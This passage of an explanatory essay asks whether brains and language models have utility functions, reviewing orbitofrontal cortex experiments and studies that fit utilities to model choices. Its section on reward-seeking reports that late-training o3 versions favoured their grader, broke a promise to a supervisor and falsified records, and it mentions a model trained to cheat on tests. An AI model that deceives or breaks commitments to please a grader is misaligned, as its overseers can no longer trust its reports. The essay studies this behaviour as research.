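Recordings can't settle this dispute because a signal that merely accompanies a choice looks much like one that causes it. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* (2022) cites experiments in which researchers electrically stimulated the orbitofrontal cortex, and concludes that the values encoded there are causally linked to choices. Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa also conclude that the region contributes to the decision itself in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* (2022).

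Experiments that damage the orbitofrontal cortex or switch it off have given mixed results. In *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* (2020), Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues switched off an area towards its outer side while mice chose between juices. The value the mice seemed to put on one juice relative to the other changed erratically, and their choices became more variable. But *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (2018) reports that switching off the inner part had no effect. The two results are compatible if only the outer part is involved in these choices.

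A strong effect from switching off an area wouldn't pass the control test, because disconnecting some of a chess computer's memory would make its moves erratic whether or not that memory held the evaluation function. Stimulation that pushes choices in a particular direction is better evidence. However, *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (2023) notes that several other regions also carry value signals, and that interfering with them influences decisions. The brain might hold one utility function spread over many regions, or several systems that each affect some choices.

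It is also unclear whether the signals are separate from beliefs. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, point out that animals don't need the orbitofrontal cortex for simple choices between rewards whose value they have directly experienced. They describe an alternative view in which the region represents how a task works and helps to predict what will happen, including how good the result will be. On this view, it is closer to a chess program's search than to its evaluation function.

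### Fitting a utility function to a language model

Researchers can put thousands of questions to a language model much more easily than to a monkey. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models on pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot". The model had to say which outcome it would prefer, answering only "A" or "B". They asked each question several times and in both orders, then combined the answers, so a model that always answered "A" would count as indifferent.

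They then fitted a random utility model, which allows an agent's utility for an outcome to vary from one occasion to the next. The utility of outcome x follows a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), and the agent picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at the time. The probability that it picks x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For example, suppose a model's utility for a parrot has a mean of 1.2, its utility for a goldfish has a mean of 0.4, and each has a variance of 0.32. The formula gives Φ(0.8/√0.64) = Φ(1), or about 0.84, so the model should choose the parrot 84% of the time.

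Under this formula, the agent picks x more than half the time exactly when x has the higher mean, so its majority choices can't form a cycle. A model with many preference cycles would therefore fit the formula badly. The fit improved as models became larger and more capable, and the estimated probability of a cycle among three outcomes fell below 1% in the largest models. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average utility of its prizes.

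Developers are unlikely to have wanted some of the fitted preferences. For example, GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have developed value systems of their own, and that developers should study and control them directly.

Like most experiments on people, the method forces a choice, so it can't reveal incomplete preferences. The researchers treated larger models' more decisive answers as a sign of completeness, but a model can answer decisively about a pair it would leave unranked if given the option.

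### When the context changes

Other tests of transitivity have mostly given similar results. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, gave ten Llama models gambles from experiments on people, including Tversky's. Only 11 of their 600 statistical comparisons produced substantial evidence against transitivity. All 11 involved versions that Meta had trained further to hold conversations or follow instructions.

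In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) tested twelve models on investments described by their average return and their risk. The models chose without writing out any reasoning. For eleven of them, at least 95.7% of the preference chains tested were transitive, and several models scored 100%. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 85.7%.

The models did much worse on a condition called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The researchers offered them two investments, then added a third that was worse than both. The third option shouldn't affect how strongly a model favours one of the original two over the other. This condition is different from the independence axiom, which concerns lotteries with a common part.

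The researchers measured the change in the odds between the original two. If the odds change by a factor of k, the score is

2/(1 + k)

which equals 1 if they don't change at all. The average scores ranged from 0.920 for the smaller Llama 3.1 model down to 0.122 for Gemma 4. A score of 0.122 means that the odds changed about fifteenfold, for example from 20 to 1 to about 1.3 to 1.

The failure often does no harm. In that example, the model still favours the same investment. Buchanan and Foster found that the order of a model's preferences was fairly stable but their strength wasn't. This instability affects the choice only when the two options are nearly equal. The score also penalises decisive models more, because the same small shift in utility changes their odds of choosing an option more. The researchers estimated that Gemma 4's choices responded most sharply to differences in utility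 and the smaller Llama's least, which may explain some of the gap between their scores.

Investments described only by return and risk are easy to rank consistently, because a model that gives each a fixed weight will never produce a cycle. There is no such formula for moral questions, and in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) found that models ranked wrongs much less consistently. They asked five models which of two wrongs was worse, such as an act of disloyalty or an act of cruelty. Each model saw six sets of examples of differing severity, each in two orders, which gave 60 sets of choices in all.

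| Condition | Choice sets that met it |
|---|---|
| The majority choices fit one ranking | 36 of 60 (60%) |
| At least 90% of choices on every pair fit one ranking | 8 of 60 (13%) |
| The choices fit a mixture of transitive rankings | 13 of 60 (22%) |

Some change between the sets is reasonable, because a minor cruelty may be less bad than a serious betrayal. But the order in which two wrongs are presented shouldn't matter, and reversing it changed the ranking or the pattern of violations in 26 of 30 cases.

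When the researchers averaged each model's answers over all twelve sets, the disorder largely disappeared. Four of the five models now had a transitive ranking, and the four rankings were nearly the same. A made-up example shows how averaging can do this:

| | One order | Opposite order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses X over Y | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| Chooses Y over Z | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| Chooses X over Z | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 |

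With the options in one order, the model prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. In the opposite order, all three preferences reverse. Averaged over both orders, its preferences rank X first, Y second and Z third, but its choices don't follow that ranking in either order.

This is a problem for *Utility Engineering*, which also combined answers from both orders. If a model merely leans towards the first option, averaging can reveal a real preference. But the average can also look more orderly than the answers it combines. Wasson and colleagues' models answered without reasoning first, and reasoning might have made their rankings steadier.

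### Whether the fitted utilities drive behaviour

Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict the utilities of outcomes from a weighted sum of a network's internal activity. The probes worked better in larger models, where they predicted choices almost as well as the directly fitted utilities did.

A successful probe shows that the model's activity contains information about utility, but not that the model uses it. The activity might instead represent something related to utility, such as how favourably people usually write about an outcome. Neuroscientists have the same difficulty with neurons whose firing rises with value.

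To test whether models acted on their utilities, the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The researchers were still asking for preferences, so this was a fairly easy test.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, ran a harder test. They fitted utilities to seven models' choices among outcomes such as saving the lives of people from different countries. The utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices held back for checking. The models then wrote essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. The researchers told each model that if its entry won, a sponsor would pay for a particular outcome, which the model had ranked high in one version of the prompt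 and low in the other.

Other models judged pairs of entries without knowing what the sponsor had promised. If the fitted utilities motivated the writers, the entries with the better prize should have won more often. The researchers ran similar comparisons with other changes to the prompt:

| Change to the prompt | How often that entry won |
|---|---|
| A prize the model ranks highly, instead of one it ranks low | 51.2% |
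| An appeal to make a strong effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, instead of "skilled" | 61.2% |
| A harmful prize, instead of no prize | 40.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from chance, so the fitted utilities didn't predict how hard the models would try. The models were able to write better, because an appeal for effort improved their work. The prize could also affect their work, since a harmful one made it worse.

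This doesn't prove that the preferences are empty. A surgeon may like one patient more than another but operate on both with equal care, and developers may have trained models to behave the same way. Zhou and Ackerman also cite work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused. But a single utility function that governed everything a model did should have affected its writing too.

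Developers can change models' preferences by training. Buchanan and Foster represented an investor's utility as

V = μ − βR

where μ is the average return, R is the square of the risk plus the square of the return, and a higher β means more caution. They trained copies of a small Llama model towards two values of β. Suppose one investment returns 6% on average with a risk of 10%, and another returns 10% with a risk of 40%:

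| | V of the safer investment | V of the riskier investment |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.0001 | 5.99 | 9.83 |
| β = 0.0045 | 5.39 | 2.35 |

A model should choose the riskier investment at the lower β and the safer one at the higher β. The trained models' choices closely matched their targets. Mazeika and colleagues similarly trained a model towards the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, and the change carried over to new situations.

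These results come close to passing the control test. But the training adjusted the network's parameters, and nobody located a utility function among them and changed only that. Someone could train a model in the same way to follow the priority heuristic, and it would then choose between gambles as intended without assigning a value to any of them.

### What training on reward puts into a model

Reinforcement learning seems a more likely source of a built-in utility function, because it maximises an explicit number. The model attempts a task, a program called a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. It would be natural to think the model ends up wanting a high score.

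Training uses a score to adjust a model, but the model needn't represent that score. In one experiment, an agent learned to play a video game that rewarded it for collecting a coin. During training, running to the right always led to the coin. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent kept running to the right and missed it.

An agent that liked running right, one that wanted coins and one that wanted reward would all have earned the same score during training. The scores therefore did not favour any one of these aims, or even having an aim. Reinforcement learning can strengthen useful actions without creating a value for their results, as Hayden and Niv suggest happens in animals.

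Experiments can test whether it also creates a desire to please the grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at four stages of reinforcement learning. None of these versions had received safety training.

The researchers changed what a model believed about its grader and watched whether its behaviour changed. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which graders preferred one style of computer code and users preferred another. A second copy read documents with the preferences swapped. The conflict is important, because a model that only wanted to please users might otherwise guess that they liked whatever graders liked. If R is how often each copy used the first style, the measure is

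R(grader prefers it, users don't) − R(users prefer it, grader doesn't).

A positive result means the model sided with the grader. The researchers ran the same comparison with other pairs, including OpenAI's leadership and European law. During reinforcement learning, the models increasingly sided with the grader, while their responses to conflicts between the other parties changed comparatively little. The trend was strong on some coding tasks and uncertain on others.

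They also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, but could complete its task only by using it. One copy had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. They broke the promise at these rates:

| | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
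| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it thought the grader wanted. Results were similar in a test that gave models an incentive to falsify records. The researchers also compared an open model, gpt-oss-120b, with a version that others had trained to cheat on tests. On one choice of coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points for the original model and 86 for the version trained to cheat.

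This is better evidence of an internal aim than a good fit to forced choices is. The two copies started out identical but learned different facts, and their behaviour then differed just as it would if each were trying to please its grader. An agent that had only learned fixed habits wouldn't have changed its behaviour so closely in line with those facts.

Still, a model could want to please a grader without having a complete utility function. The experiment didn't measure how much else a model would give up for the grader's approval. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as something a model may do on some tasks and not others. They also can't tell whether a model wants approval for its own sake or to get something else, such as avoiding further changes to itself.

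In the one cited study that interfered with a model's internal activity, Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 represents its grader internally, and that suppressing this representation changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. The representation therefore influences what the model does, but it could be a belief about who is checking the work. Suppressing it would then be like making a student forget about an exam, which would change the student's behaviour without changing what the student wants.

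### Systematic and random mistakes

If a capable model had a fixed but unwanted goal, its failures should tend to point the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of models' error was systematic and how much was random. They used a standard formula:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average answer and the right one, and variance measures how much the answers differ from each other. Suppose the right answer to a question is 10 and a model answers it four times:

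| Answers | Bias² | Variance | Random share of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 12, 12, 12 | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| 10, 14, 10, 14 | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| 8, 12, 8, 12 | 0 | 4 | 100% |

The researchers applied versions of this measure to science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The random share of a model's error tended to be larger when the model reasoned for longer or took more actions. This was partly because harder questions take longer, but the pattern also held between long and short attempts at the same question.

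In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors overall. As the models grew, their remaining errors became more systematic on easy questions and more random on the hardest ones, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Averaging several answers reduced the random part of the error, as the theory predicts, but an agent often can't do this when its actions are irreversible.

Hägele and colleagues infer that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This inference goes well beyond their data. The models date from 2025, and most of the tasks had a known right answer, so the study mainly measured how reliably models solved problems. A chess program with a built-in utility function will still make random mistakes if it examines random moves when it is short of time.

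The paper also says its tasks probably didn't reward the wrong thing. Where training does reward the wrong thing, the paper raises the concern that systematic error will dominate as models improve, because a capable model will reliably do what its training rewarded. The late versions of o3 are an example, since they broke their promises more consistently than the early ones when they believed the grader rewarded it.

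### How each system does on the tests

| | Common scale | Separation | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program with set values for a win, draw and loss | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Brain | Passes in part, mainly for simple goods such as juice | Not shown | Passes in part, since stimulation can shift choices |
| Language model | Passes in part, for the order of some preferences but not their strength | Not shown | Not shown, although training can change choices |

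"Not shown" leaves open whether a system has a utility function. A language model could have one that researchers haven't found, perhaps covering only some of its tasks. A convincing experiment would change the network's internals to raise the utility of a single outcome, such as getting a parrot. The model should then choose the parrot more often by the amount the formula predicts and take bigger risks to get one, while its forecasts of how likely it is to get one should stay the same.
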